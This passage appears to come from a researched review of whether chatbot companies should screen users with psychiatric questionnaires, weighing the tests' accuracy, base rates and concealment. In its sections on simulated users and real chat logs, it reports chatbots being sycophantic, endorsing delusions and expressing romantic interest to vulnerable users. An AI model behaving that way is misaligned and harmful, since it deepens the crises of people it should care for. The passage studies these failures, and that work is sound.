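A question about past psychosis would have missed the 17 patients who were having their first episode, about 61% of those harmed. A question about any earlier treatment would have flagged most of those harmed, but also nearly all the users who were not. None of the differences in earlier treatment or hospital stays between the two groups was statistically significant, though with groups this small the study could easily have missed a real difference.

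These findings do not show that past psychosis protects people, because the way the researchers selected patients fills the group with harmless use with people who have a long psychiatric history. For example, a patient with a psychotic disorder who only asks ChatGPT for recipes will usually have received the diagnosis after an earlier episode. A fair test would also include people who have never been psychotic. The high rates of earlier treatment are also unsurprising, since the search covered only people in mental health care. It would have missed anyone who fell ill and never saw a psychiatrist, or saw one elsewhere.

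Bergson and colleagues also found that the chatbot seemed to worsen existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and to bring on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Taken with the 17 first episodes, this suggests that many of the patients were already becoming ill but had not yet been diagnosed with psychosis. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable in this early phase. A questionnaire would have to detect this phase from current symptoms, because the person's history would not reveal it.

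### What simulated users can show

Researchers cannot ethically test the effects of a flattering chatbot on a manic person. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user instead. Their method, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, help with a risky plan, or a close bond with the chatbot. Each of the resulting 30 characters had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten exchanges each. Another language model scored the chatbot's behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

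The chatbots behaved worst with users who had signs of psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their behavior also depended on which of six things the user wanted. It was worst when users glorified an extreme mental state, sought dependence on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky, and best when they wanted reassurance. The chatbots generally handled obsessive-compulsive users well, but did worse when those users sought dependence or help with a risky plan. They behaved significantly better with simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things.

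This is the best experimental support for the idea that an agreeable chatbot is more hazardous for some people than for others. But it tested how chatbots behave with simulated users, so it cannot show whether real users would become ill. The language model playing the user had instructions to provoke failures while staying in character, so the scores do not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The scoring may also account for part of the gap between vulnerable and healthy users, since the same words of agreement are more worrying when the person with a grand plan is manic than when they are healthy.

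To check their method, Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate samples of the conversations. The clinicians mostly found them realistic and agreed only moderately with the automatic scores, about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers describe the characters as approximations of real patients and say the method is not meant to predict risk for individuals. They accessed the models directly, without the extra safeguards that a consumer app may have.

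Large differences in safety between the chatbots also complicate the case for screening. If a model behaves well with everyone, knowing a user's history adds little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently safe across the characters, averaging about 1.0, close to the lowest possible score. GPT-5, the next best, averaged about 3.0, and Grok 4 did worst. The newer models were generally safer than their predecessors, except for Grok.

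The researchers also took the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation and replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply was much safer. The user's vulnerability was the same, so the message had made a difference. A sign-up questionnaire would not record what a user later says in a conversation. The simulated users were also ill during the conversation. SIM-VAIL did not test someone who had been manic five years earlier and was now well, although a question about psychiatric history would flag that person too.

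### What real conversations show

Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported delusional spirals. Augustin and colleagues summarize this analysis, the largest of its kind. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed too readily, and more than 45% of all messages had delusional content. Conversations tended to continue after the chatbot expressed romantic interest or endorsed a delusion.

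These logs are much more useful for studying how a spiral develops than for predicting who is likely to enter one. All 19 people had reported harm, so there are no unharmed users to compare them with. Abesadze and colleagues found ages and sexes for only four of them. Their summary mentions existing disorders among the participants but also "self-diagnoses", which a clinician might not confirm. Analyzing equally long logs from people who stayed well would be more useful for screening. If chatbots had flattered those people just as much, differences between users would seem more important in explaining the harm.

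Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations includes uneventful ones. Augustin and colleagues note that signs of vulnerability and of attachment to the chatbot were most strongly associated with escalation. But the researchers identified both from the conversations themselves, so the finding does not show that a screening form would have identified the same people beforehand.

### Traits, states and patterns of use

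Much of what case reports and reviews call vulnerability is temporary. Past psychosis, a family history of it, and schizotypal traits, which include a tendency toward unusual beliefs and suspicion, are lasting. Lack of sleep, drug use, grief and manic episodes are passing states. Long sessions at night are a pattern of use that can begin months after someone opens an account. These factors often occur together. The 26-year-old woman's delusions appeared after about two sleepless nights of talking to the chatbot while she was taking a stimulant. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes chatbot use as one of several interacting factors in a patient's deterioration, not the primary cause.

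| What might raise the risk | Could a questionnaire at sign-up catch it? |
|---|---|
| Past psychosis or mania | Yes, if the person recognized it or had a diagnosis |
| Psychosis in the family | Yes, if the person knows about it |
| Schizotypal traits | Partly, with a longer questionnaire made for the purpose |
| Lack of sleep, drug use or recent bereavement | Only if it is happening when the person signs up |
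| An episode of psychosis or mania that is just beginning | Only if it has begun by then, and the person notices or reports the change |
| Long sessions at night or growing attachment to the chatbot | Not for a new user; account records could show the hours |

The PHQ-9 and the C-SSRS would catch less than this, since neither includes questions about past psychosis, family history or drug use. The PHQ-9 covers only the previous two weeks. It includes a question about trouble sleeping, but someone who is manic may sleep three hours a night and feel nothing is wrong. The C-SSRS also covers earlier periods, so it could identify people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior.

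Repeating the screening every few months would catch more temporary states, but many episodes would still develop entirely between two screenings. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users drifting toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. The Danish man's illness developed over eight weeks. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who had spent more than 300 hours with a chatbot. A company could track those hours without asking about his health, but heavy use alone does not show whether someone is losing touch with reality or writing a novel.

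In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long had delusions about radio, television and the internet, and they regard the chatbot cases as a familiar illness in a new setting. They accept that chatbots increase the risk because, unlike television, they respond to the user. If chatbots mostly change what delusions are about, and not who develops them, a questionnaire might predict psychosis well and still prevent little harm, because many of the people it identified would have become psychotic without a chatbot.

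### The study that would settle it

Research therefore has to measure the additional harm that chatbots cause and find out who suffers it. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 users have had psychosis before, and that using a chatbot raises their chance of an episode over the next year by 2 percentage points. Among the other 98,000, it raises the chance by 0.1 points. The added risk is 20 times as high for a person with a history. But the chatbot causes 40 extra episodes among people with a history and 98 among those without, so even if screening identified every user with past psychosis, it would find only 29% of those harmed. These numbers are invented, and no study has yet measured the real ones.

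A suitable cohort study would recruit adults before they started using a chatbot heavily, and record their psychiatric and family history, current symptoms, sleep and drug use. It would also need people with similar histories who used chatbots little or not at all. With participants' consent, researchers would collect account records of how long and at what hours each person used the chatbot, and ask brief questions about mood and sleep every week or two. Hudon and Stip similarly propose studying exposure and vulnerability together, to see whether the same amount of use is more dangerous for some people than for others. After a year or more, clinicians who did not know how much each person had used a chatbot would judge who had developed delusions, mania or a suicidal crisis, and whose existing symptoms had worsened.

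A study of whether psychiatric history predicts harm would have to be large. If one person in 2,000 had a new episode of psychosis or mania during the year, a study of 20,000 people would include about ten such cases, too few to compare people with and without a history. A study of 200,000 would include about 100. Researchers could save money by deliberately recruiting many people with past psychosis, as long as they corrected for this when estimating what share of all harmed users had a history.

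Even then, people who are becoming ill may start using chatbots more, which would make heavy use look like the cause. Dated records of sleep, symptoms and use would help show which came first. A randomized trial could go further by giving some consenting participants a less agreeable version of the chatbot. If that version prevented episodes mainly among people with past psychosis, a company would have grounds to ask users about that history. If it prevented as many among people with no history, the company would have better reason to change the chatbot for everyone.

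## How accurate questionnaires would be across a whole user base

Nobody has yet run such a study, so a company that wanted to screen its users today would have to borrow questionnaires designed for other purposes. The most likely candidates are the PHQ-9 for depression, a short version of the C-SSRS for suicidal thoughts, the PQ-16 for early signs of psychosis, and the Mood Disorder Questionnaire for bipolar disorder. Researchers have measured the sensitivity and specificity of all four, but those figures hold only for the kinds of people and outcomes studied. Many of the participants were patients, and none of the outcomes was harm from a chatbot.

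### What the questionnaires ask and how researchers tested them

Each of the nine answers on the PHQ-9 is scored from 0 to 3, depending on how often a symptom has bothered the person in the past two weeks. A total of 10 or more out of 27 usually counts as positive. Researchers test the questionnaire's accuracy by interviewing the same people to see who meets the diagnostic criteria for major depression. In *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*, Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019) combined individual records from 58 studies and found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%. In *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021) expanded the data to 100 studies and 44,503 people and found that both figures were 85%.

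Both results come from studies that used interviews designed for trained clinicians, who could use their own judgment. In the larger collection, these studies covered 11,234 people. When interviewers read from a fixed script instead, the PHQ-9 seemed to catch only 64% of people with depression. Negeri and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the scripted interviews, which tend to result in depression diagnoses for people who don't have it, so the true figure is probably closer to 85%.

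Of the four, the PHQ-9 is best suited to a general audience, since the researchers excluded people recruited from psychiatric settings or because of known depressive symptoms. But only 567 of the 11,234 participants came from outside medical care. Specificity was typically about five percentage points lower in people under 60 than in older people, and somewhat lower in women than in men, so a young user base would produce more false alarms. However, specificity rose to 89% among people with no current mental health diagnosis or treatment, the people a screening program is meant to find.

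The C-SSRS screener has up to six questions. Five cover the past month, rising in severity from a wish to be dead to a suicide plan, and the sixth covers suicidal behavior in the past three months. In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) compared the scores of 18,684 patients at a psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm with later deaths by suicide, rather than with a diagnosis. Of the 30 patients who died by suicide within a month, 16 had scored 3 or more on the five-point scale of suicidal thoughts, a sensitivity of about 53%. Specificity was about 76%.

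The screener missed more deaths at a general hospital. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) covers 92,643 adult emergency patients in the United States, 11 of whom died by suicide within a month. The screener flagged two of the 11, a sensitivity of 18%, and its specificity was 99%. With so few deaths, the sensitivity could be anywhere from zero to about 40%. The screener did better at predicting another emergency visit for self-harm, with a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 97%.

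Trained staff in Stockholm also asked the questions in person. Neither study tested showing the same questions on a screen to someone who may be alone, as an app would.

The PQ-16 has 16 true-or-false statements, mostly about odd perceptions, unusual beliefs and suspicion. Researchers compare its results with an interview that identifies "clinical high risk" rather than psychosis itself. People at clinical high risk have mild or brief psychotic symptoms or other signs that a psychotic disorder may develop. Studies have found that between 10% and 50% of them become psychotic within two to five years, so many people whom the questionnaire flags correctly will not develop psychosis in that time.

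The Mood Disorder Questionnaire asks whether a person has ever had a period with any of 13 symptoms of mania. The result is positive if the person reports at least seven symptoms, had several of them at the same time, and had problems because of them. Researchers compare the results with diagnoses of bipolar disorder made by interview.

### From patients to the public

Researchers have tested the PQ-16 and the Mood Disorder Questionnaire in clinics and among the public. Both performed much worse among the public, though in opposite ways.

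In the original Dutch study of 420 young adults seeking mental health care, the PQ-16 had a sensitivity and specificity of 87% when agreeing with six or more statements counted as a positive result. *Using Online Screening in the General Population* (McDonald, Christoforidou and colleagues, 2018) tested it on a website, with people invited through university emails, posters and letters from family doctors. Of these studies, it is the closest to a sign-up screen. About 2,300 people completed the questionnaire, and 52% scored six or more. Among those who came for an interview, sensitivity was 81% but specificity was only 44%.

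That 44% is probably too pessimistic for the general public. The researchers mainly interviewed people who had scored high on the PQ-16 or a second questionnaire, and only 27 who had scored low on both. This lowers the measured specificity and raises the measured sensitivity. People who volunteer for such a study may also have more unusual experiences than average. Even so, a threshold that flags half of the volunteers would be unusable on a consumer app.

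A Brazilian study had similar results in adults who weren't seeking help. In *Screening the Community for Individuals at Clinical High Risk (CHR) for Psychosis*, Loch, Ara and colleagues (2025) found that a threshold of eight worked best, with 87% sensitivity and 54% specificity. They too interviewed mostly high scorers, and they warn against applying the results to the general population. They also report that the PQ-B, a 21-item relative of the PQ-16, has 89% sensitivity and 58% specificity. *Addressing the elephant in the screening room* offers one explanation for so many false alarms, which is that a statement many people agree with when they aren't seeking help may describe normal experience rather than a risk of psychosis.

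The Mood Disorder Questionnaire was less sensitive in the general population than in psychiatric clinics. *Development and validation of a screening instrument for bipolar spectrum disorder* (2000) tested it in 198 outpatients at clinics that mainly treat mood disorders and found a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 90%. In *Validity of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire*, researchers telephoned 695 people from a large sample of the US population. Specificity was 97%, but sensitivity was only 28%, so the questionnaire missed nearly three-quarters of the people with bipolar disorder.

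Part of the reason may be that many clinic patients already know their diagnosis. *Mood Disorder Questionnaire*, a page by the psychological testing company NovoPsych, cites a 2024 analysis of 21 studies in which the questionnaire's overall sensitivity was 62%, but only 37% in studies that excluded people with known bipolar disorder. People who have never discussed their manic episodes with a psychiatrist may remember only a wonderful, productive month and fail to recognize the episodes on a form.

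| Questionnaire | Researchers compared it with | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, score of 10 or more | Major depression at interview | Mostly medical patients | 85% | 85% |
| C-SSRS screener, score of 3 or more | Suicide within a month | Psychiatric emergency patients in Stockholm | 53% | 76% |
| C-SSRS screener | Suicide within a month | Emergency patients at a US hospital | 18% | 99% |
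| PQ-16, score of 6 or more | Clinical high risk of psychosis at interview | Dutch adults seeking mental health care | 87% | 87% |
| PQ-16, score of 6 or more | Clinical high risk of psychosis at interview | Online volunteers in Scotland | 81% | 44% |
| Mood Disorder Questionnaire | Bipolar disorder at interview | Outpatients at mood clinics | 73% | 90% |
| Mood Disorder Questionnaire | Bipolar disorder at interview | US general population | 28% | 97% |

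Clinical high risk of psychosis is also less common outside clinics. *Prevalence of Individuals at Clinical High-Risk of Psychosis in the General Population*, which pooled 35 studies, found it in 19.2% of people in clinical samples but only 1.7% of the general population. If the PQ-16 were as accurate among the public as it was in the Dutch clinics, about 10% of the people it flagged would be at high risk. With the accuracy measured in Scotland, about 2% would be.

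### Screening 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot company gives the PHQ-9 to 100 million users, of whom 8% are depressed, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. Of the 8 million depressed users, the test flags 6.8 million and misses 1.2 million. It also flags 15% of the 92 million who aren't depressed, or 13.8 million people. So 6.8 million of the 20.6 million users who test positive are depressed, a PPV of about 33%. ChatGPT has about 12 times as many weekly users, so the same test would wrongly flag about 166 million of them.

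Some of the people wrongly flagged would have a few symptoms of depression, or a different problem that produces similar answers. Similarly, *Can adaptive hyperactivation result in a positive score* lists post-traumatic stress, anxiety and eating disorders among the diagnoses that researchers found in people wrongly flagged as bipolar by the Mood Disorder Questionnaire. A company offering general support might be glad to have found these people, but one that used the result to refuse them access would be acting on a condition they don't have.

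A rarer condition, with a base rate of 0.5%, affects 500,000 of the 100 million users. The test correctly flags 425,000 of them and wrongly flags 14.9 million others, so the PPV is about 3%. The number of false alarms is almost the same as for the more common condition, because nearly all users are unaffected in both cases.

The company could raise the threshold. Negeri and colleagues give the accuracy of the PHQ-9 at every threshold from 5 to 15, and some of these produce the following results for the same 100 million users, with 8% depressed:

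| Score needed for a flag | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 7.8 million | 43.2 million | 0.2 million | 15% |
| 10 or more | 6.8 million | 13.8 million | 1.2 million | 33% |
| 12 or more | 6.0 million | 9.2 million | 2.0 million | 39% |
| 15 or more | 4.2 million | 3.7 million | 3.8 million | 53% |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 15 removes about 10 million false alarms but makes the test miss nearly half of the depressed users. The usual threshold of 10 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Negeri and colleagues point out that this isn't a clinical reason to choose it. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which for a company depends on what it does to the people it flags. A threshold of 15 might suit a response with serious consequences, and a threshold of 5 a trivial one.

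A second test can remove more false alarms. Suppose that the 20.6 million flagged users take another test with 85% sensitivity and specificity, and that its errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag 5.8 million depressed users and 2.1 million others, raising the PPV to about 74%. The two tests together would miss 2.2 million depressed users. At the 0.5% base rate, the PPV after both tests would be only about 14%.

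But two questionnaires about similar symptoms will often make the same mistakes. A new parent who reports exhaustion, poor sleep and trouble concentrating on the first form will report them on the second too. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the people the first had wrongly flagged, instead of 15%, the PPV after both would be about 46%.

An interview with a clinician would be a more independent check, and it is how doctors normally follow up a positive PHQ-9. But half-hour interviews with 20.6 million people would take 10.3 million hours. If a clinician can do 1,500 hours of interviews a year, the company would need nearly 7,000 clinicians for a year to complete one round of screening.

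### Having a condition and being harmed by a chatbot

All of these figures show how well the four questionnaires detect a condition. Their sensitivity and specificity for identifying people whom a chatbot would harm are unknown, because none of the studies recorded chatbot use or its effects.

An invented example shows how much lower the PPV for harm could be. Suppose chatbots seriously harm 100,000 of the 100 million users in a year, and 60% of those harmed were depressed when they signed up, compared with 8% of all users. Depression would then be a strong risk factor. The PHQ-9 would flag 51,000 of the 60,000 harmed users who were depressed, and 6,000 of the 40,000 who were not. In total, 57,000 of the 20.6 million flagged users would go on to be harmed, or about one in 360, and the screen would miss the other 43,000 harmed users.

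A better depression test would not help much. A perfect one would flag all 8 million depressed users and no one else, but the chatbot would harm only 60,000 of them, or about one in 130. Some of the others might benefit from it. To do better, researchers would have to develop questions that predict harm itself.

### How well anyone can predict suicide

Psychiatrists have been trying for decades to predict suicide, one of the harms at issue. Suicide is also unusually easy to study, because countries record deaths and researchers can link those records to earlier assessments.

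Suicidal thoughts are the most obvious warning sign of suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Suicidal thoughts predicted later suicide with a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%. Outside psychiatric settings, in groups such as primary care patients and soldiers, specificity was 96% but sensitivity was only 22%, meaning that nearly 80% of those who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed.

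The positive predictive value (PPV) outside psychiatric settings was 0.3%, so about three in 1,000 people who expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide, in studies that often followed people for years. Results varied widely between studies, and McHugh and colleagues urge caution about the averages. But because suicide is rare, any test would have a low PPV. Thirteen of the 18,684 patients in Stockholm died by suicide within a week. Bjureberg and colleagues calculated that even a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have had a PPV of 1.3% for those deaths.

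Suicidal thoughts still matter, because a person who has them is in distress and may need help now, whether or not they would ever have attempted suicide. McHugh and colleagues say that clinicians should always ask about them for this reason. A platform could ask for the same reason, but its purpose would then be to offer care to people in distress, which does not justify refusing them access because they might die by suicide.

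Statistical models of suicide risk can combine hundreds of facts about a person, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier hospital visits. The best-known review of these models, by Belsher and colleagues (2019), covered five countries. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* reports that most of the models were good overall at distinguishing people who would die by suicide from those who would not, scoring at least 0.80 where 1 would be perfect. But in most of them, a flagged person's chance of dying by suicide was 1% or less. *Suicide and the agent–host–environment triad*, which also discusses the review, calls such values "frustratingly low".

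Later models do better at predicting suicide attempts, which are more common than deaths. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* used health records to predict attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health clinic. The 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for 18% of the attempts, with a PPV of 11%. A much simpler model did nearly as well, identifying 16% of the attempts with a PPV of 10%. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) note that the number of such models has grown substantially, but their value in assessing risk remains disputed.

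A PPV of 11% could justify a phone call from a clinic. But the people in that study were already mental health patients, and the models used their medical histories. A chatbot company would be screening anyone who opens an account, without access to their medical history.

### What health authorities recommend

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance for the health service in England. Its 2022 guideline on self-harm advises clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide, or to decide who should be offered treatment or who should be discharged. It advises them instead to ask what each person needs and how to keep that person safe.

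NICE's guidance is for health professionals and doesn't bind chatbot companies, and access to a chatbot is not medical treatment. But the same reasoning applies to a company that refuses everyone above a certain C-SSRS score. It would be using a scale to sort people by predicted danger, which NICE considers too unreliable even for trained staff who see the patient in person.

In June 2023, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on preventive care, recommended screening all adults for depression. For suicide risk, it found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults who have no recognized symptoms. A supporter of pre-use screening can therefore cite the Task Force in favor of the PHQ-9 but not the C-SSRS.

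Even for depression, support for screening is limited. The recommendation is for primary care, where a doctor can follow up a positive result with an interview and offer treatment. Authorities elsewhere have considered the question and disagreed. As of 2021, neither the Canadian task force nor the UK's screening committee recommended screening for depression, according to Negeri and colleagues. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one trial that had randomly assigned people to screening or no screening and used the PHQ-9 or a nearly identical version. It enrolled heart patients and found no benefit. But only 7% of participants screened positive, fewer than 40 in each group that received an intervention, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

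### When a rough test might be good enough

Supporters of screening can reply that a test only has to be accurate enough for the response that follows. Bjureberg and colleagues take this view of the C-SSRS screener. They would use it only where false alarms are acceptable, such as in deciding whom to assess more fully or offer a safety plan, phone follow-up or a digital program. They think deaths among high scorers are too few to justify admitting all of them to a hospital. On a chatbot platform, the equivalent would be to show high scorers a helpline number without locking them out.

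Simpson, Loh and Goans, who worked on the American study of 92,643 patients, disagree. In *New data on suicide risk assessment in the emergency department* (2021), they argue that emergency departments should not use the screener to guide any psychiatric services, mainly because of the deaths it misses. A service offered only to people who score high would miss around half of those who will die within a month, or more than half based on their own study.

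A mild response removes most of the harm of a false alarm, but it also weakens the case for testing. Suppose that answering the PHQ-9 takes two minutes and reading a message about where to find help takes ten seconds. If 100 million users answered the questionnaire, they would spend about 3.3 million hours on it. Showing them all the message instead would take less than a tenth as long, and it would reach the 1.2 million depressed users whom the test misses. When the response takes so little time, the company might as well skip the questionnaire.

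Screening makes more sense when the response is harmless to someone flagged by mistake but too expensive or annoying to give to everyone, such as an offer to speak with a counselor. Even then, the company could instead offer a counselor to anyone who asks. The questionnaire improves on this only if it reaches people who would not have asked and they accept the offer. Some people realize they are depressed only when they see their symptoms listed, and the questions themselves might help them. A company could let them take the test privately, without recording the score or attaching any consequence to it.

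### How quickly a score goes out of date

Levis and colleagues' review of the PHQ-9's accuracy included only studies in which the interview took place within two weeks of the questionnaire, because a diagnosis of depression depends on symptoms over the previous two weeks. The 85% figures therefore apply to a recent score and don't show how well a score from January identifies who is depressed in June.

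The Stockholm study suggests that the C-SSRS identifies a smaller share of suicides over longer periods. Seven of the 13 patients who died by suicide within a week had scored 3 or more, as had 16 of the 30 who died within a month and 44 of the 107 (41%) who died within a year. The early figures are based on very few deaths, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But a decline fits with other evidence that suicidal thoughts can come and go over short periods. McHugh and colleagues think it likely that many people who died without having reported such thoughts developed them closer to their deaths.

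Symptoms of psychosis can also appear after a negative result. Of the 27 low scorers whom McDonald and colleagues interviewed, two were at clinical high risk. The interviews took place a considerable time after the questionnaire, and the researchers suspect that the symptoms began in between. The Mood Disorder Questionnaire avoids part of this problem because it covers the person's whole life, including past manic episodes, but it cannot detect a first episode that happens after the person completes it.

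Repeating the questionnaire would produce new false alarms in each round. With a specificity of 85%, a single PHQ-9 flags 15% of users who aren't depressed. If the company gave it every three months and errors were independent between rounds, 48% of users who stayed well all year would receive at least one false alarm, or 44 million people in the earlier example. The same people would tend to be flagged each time, so the actual share would fall between 15% and 48%. With a threshold of 15 points, it would fall between 4% and 15%, but each round would miss nearly half of the depressed users.

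The company would also have to decide how long a flag lasts. If it expires after two weeks, the period the PHQ-9 covers, users with high scores would have to retake the test every two weeks. If it lasts until the next quarterly test, people who have recovered would stay restricted for months. Dong and Wang's proposal to retest users when their behavior shifts markedly would require far fewer tests, but the company would need a reliable way to detect the shift.

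## Whether users would answer truthfully

The studies behind the PHQ-9's 85% figures tested people who had little to lose by scoring high. If a company restricted access based on the score, people who wanted to use the chatbot would have a reason to understate their symptoms. The answers range from "not at all" to "nearly every day", so users could easily tell which ones would allow them access. The published figures also don't account for all concealment, because the studies count someone who hides their depression both on the form and in the interview as healthy.

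### Soldiers who give their names

US troops returning from deployment have to fill out a health form with questions about depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts, and the answers go into their medical records. In 2008, Army researchers led by Christopher Warner asked 2,500 soldiers about to leave Iraq to answer the same questions anonymously as well, and 1,712 did. On the routine form, 4.2% met the criteria for depression or PTSD, compared with 12.1% on the anonymous one, according to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* (2011). The share reporting suicidal thoughts was 1.2% on the routine form and 4.7% on the anonymous one.

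Many soldiers believed that a positive result would delay their return home, though this was never official policy. They also worried about their careers. Soldiers with problems may have been more eager to take the voluntary survey, which would exaggerate the gap between its results and those of the routine screening. But a fifth of those who screened positive said they were uncomfortable answering the routine questions honestly.

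A British study comes closer to isolating the effect of giving a name. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, surveyed 611 military personnel in Iraq and made every other questionnaire anonymous. They promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care. Symptoms of common mental disorders appeared in 18.1% of the named group and 22.9% of the anonymous group, a difference that could be due to chance. Probable PTSD was more common in the anonymous group, at 4.8% against 1.7%, but those percentages represent only 15 people and five people. Giving a name may therefore discourage some answers even when the answers have no consequences, though the evidence for this is much weaker than it would appear from the American figures alone.

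Answers can also be checked against medical records. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* did this for US service members who completed a health form before going to Afghanistan in 2007. Of those with a recent mental health diagnosis, only 48.2% answered yes when asked whether they had sought mental health counseling or care in the past year. The study covered only people who then deployed, so it may have left out some who told the truth and had to stay behind.

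### Pilots who could lose their license to fly

Airline pilots already face something like this screening. To keep flying, European pilots must renew a medical certificate every year, and anxiety or depression is a ground for suspending it. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller et al., 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 1,220 members of a French pilots' union. In the survey, 28.3% said they did not report psychological symptoms to the medical examiner for fear of losing the certificate, and another fifth left the question blank.

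The pilots with the most symptoms were the most likely to hide them:

| Result on a depression questionnaire | Pilots who answered both questions | Hid symptoms from the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| No depressive disorder | 826 | 30% |
| Suspected depressive disorder | 97 | 60% |
| Confirmed depressive disorder | 49 | 78% |

"Confirmed" here means a high score, since nobody interviewed the pilots. This pattern is bad for screening because the people it most needs to find have the strongest reason to hide their symptoms. But the survey also included a question about whether pilots would report their symptoms if doing so could not affect their careers. Of the 44 pilots with the highest depression scores who answered it, 37 said they would. They were only predicting their own behavior, but their answers suggest that most of them were hiding symptoms because reporting them could hurt their careers.

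American pilots give similar accounts. The Air Line Pilots Association's *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023) reports on a survey in which 56.1% of pilots had avoided health care, mainly for fear of losing their certificate, and 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information. The researchers recruited through social media and Air Force clinics, according to Practical Neurology's *airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study*, so the percentages may not hold for pilots in general.

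A chatbot user has less reason to lie than a pilot, since a user who is refused would lose access to a tool rather than their livelihood. But lying is much easier for the user, who only has to click a different box, than for a pilot, who has to deceive a doctor in person and could lose a career if caught.

### Denying suicidal thoughts

In the review by McHugh and colleagues, about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, but they may not have lied. The cohort studies followed people for an average of nine years, long enough for someone who answered honestly to become suicidal afterward. Even the Stockholm patients who died within a week of a low C-SSRS score may have answered honestly, since a crisis can develop in days.

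Better evidence of concealment comes from people known to have had suicidal thoughts. About half deny them when asked, according to psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies, described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). He says patients often fear being shamed, hospitalized or accused of seeking attention. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* also lists fears of losing privacy and being labeled a "risk".

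Even an offer of help can discourage people from answering honestly. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, participants answered repeated surveys on their phones. A researcher contacted those who rated their suicidal thoughts high enough, but nobody risked losing access to anything. Afterward, 81 people recalled having suicidal thoughts during a survey, and 48 of them (59%) admitted that they had understated or concealed them. The rate of understating was highest, at about 65%, among people who had been contacted at least twice. They may have learned which answers led to a call, or they may have been more unwell.

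### Telling a computer what one won't tell a person

Supporters of screening can respond that people may answer an app more truthfully than they would a doctor or a commanding officer. *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, by Miers and Yeh, argues that people are often more candid with computers because no human is there to judge them or feel burdened. Some evidence supports this. A Dutch survey of 14,322 adults, *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, found 719 who reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of those, 48% had not told anyone, so they reported on a questionnaire what they had kept from family, friends and doctors. *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* cites a study in which a self-administered computer test detected mood disorders more accurately than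 interviews by family doctors.

*Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic* made a small comparison between pilots' answers on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and their answers in an interview. Six pilots reported current or recent suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire. In the interview, two of the six confirmed them, two said they had had such thoughts only in the past, and two denied them. Another pilot reported suicidal thoughts in the interview but not on the questionnaire.

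None of these studies made access depend on the answers. Miers and Yeh argue that fear of unwanted intervention deters people from seeking help, and that people are more candid with chatbots partly because companies generally don't contact the police. If so, candor depends on what people expect to happen next as well as on who is asking, and a screen that blocked access would lose some of the extra candor people show a computer.

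Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist did not know she was suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a log of nearly 1,800 pages that her best friend found on her laptop months after her death. Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as recipes and job applications, but she also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry and told it about her suicidal thoughts. It urged her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number. The December before she died, she did tell her parents that she was suicidal, but she told them not to worry.

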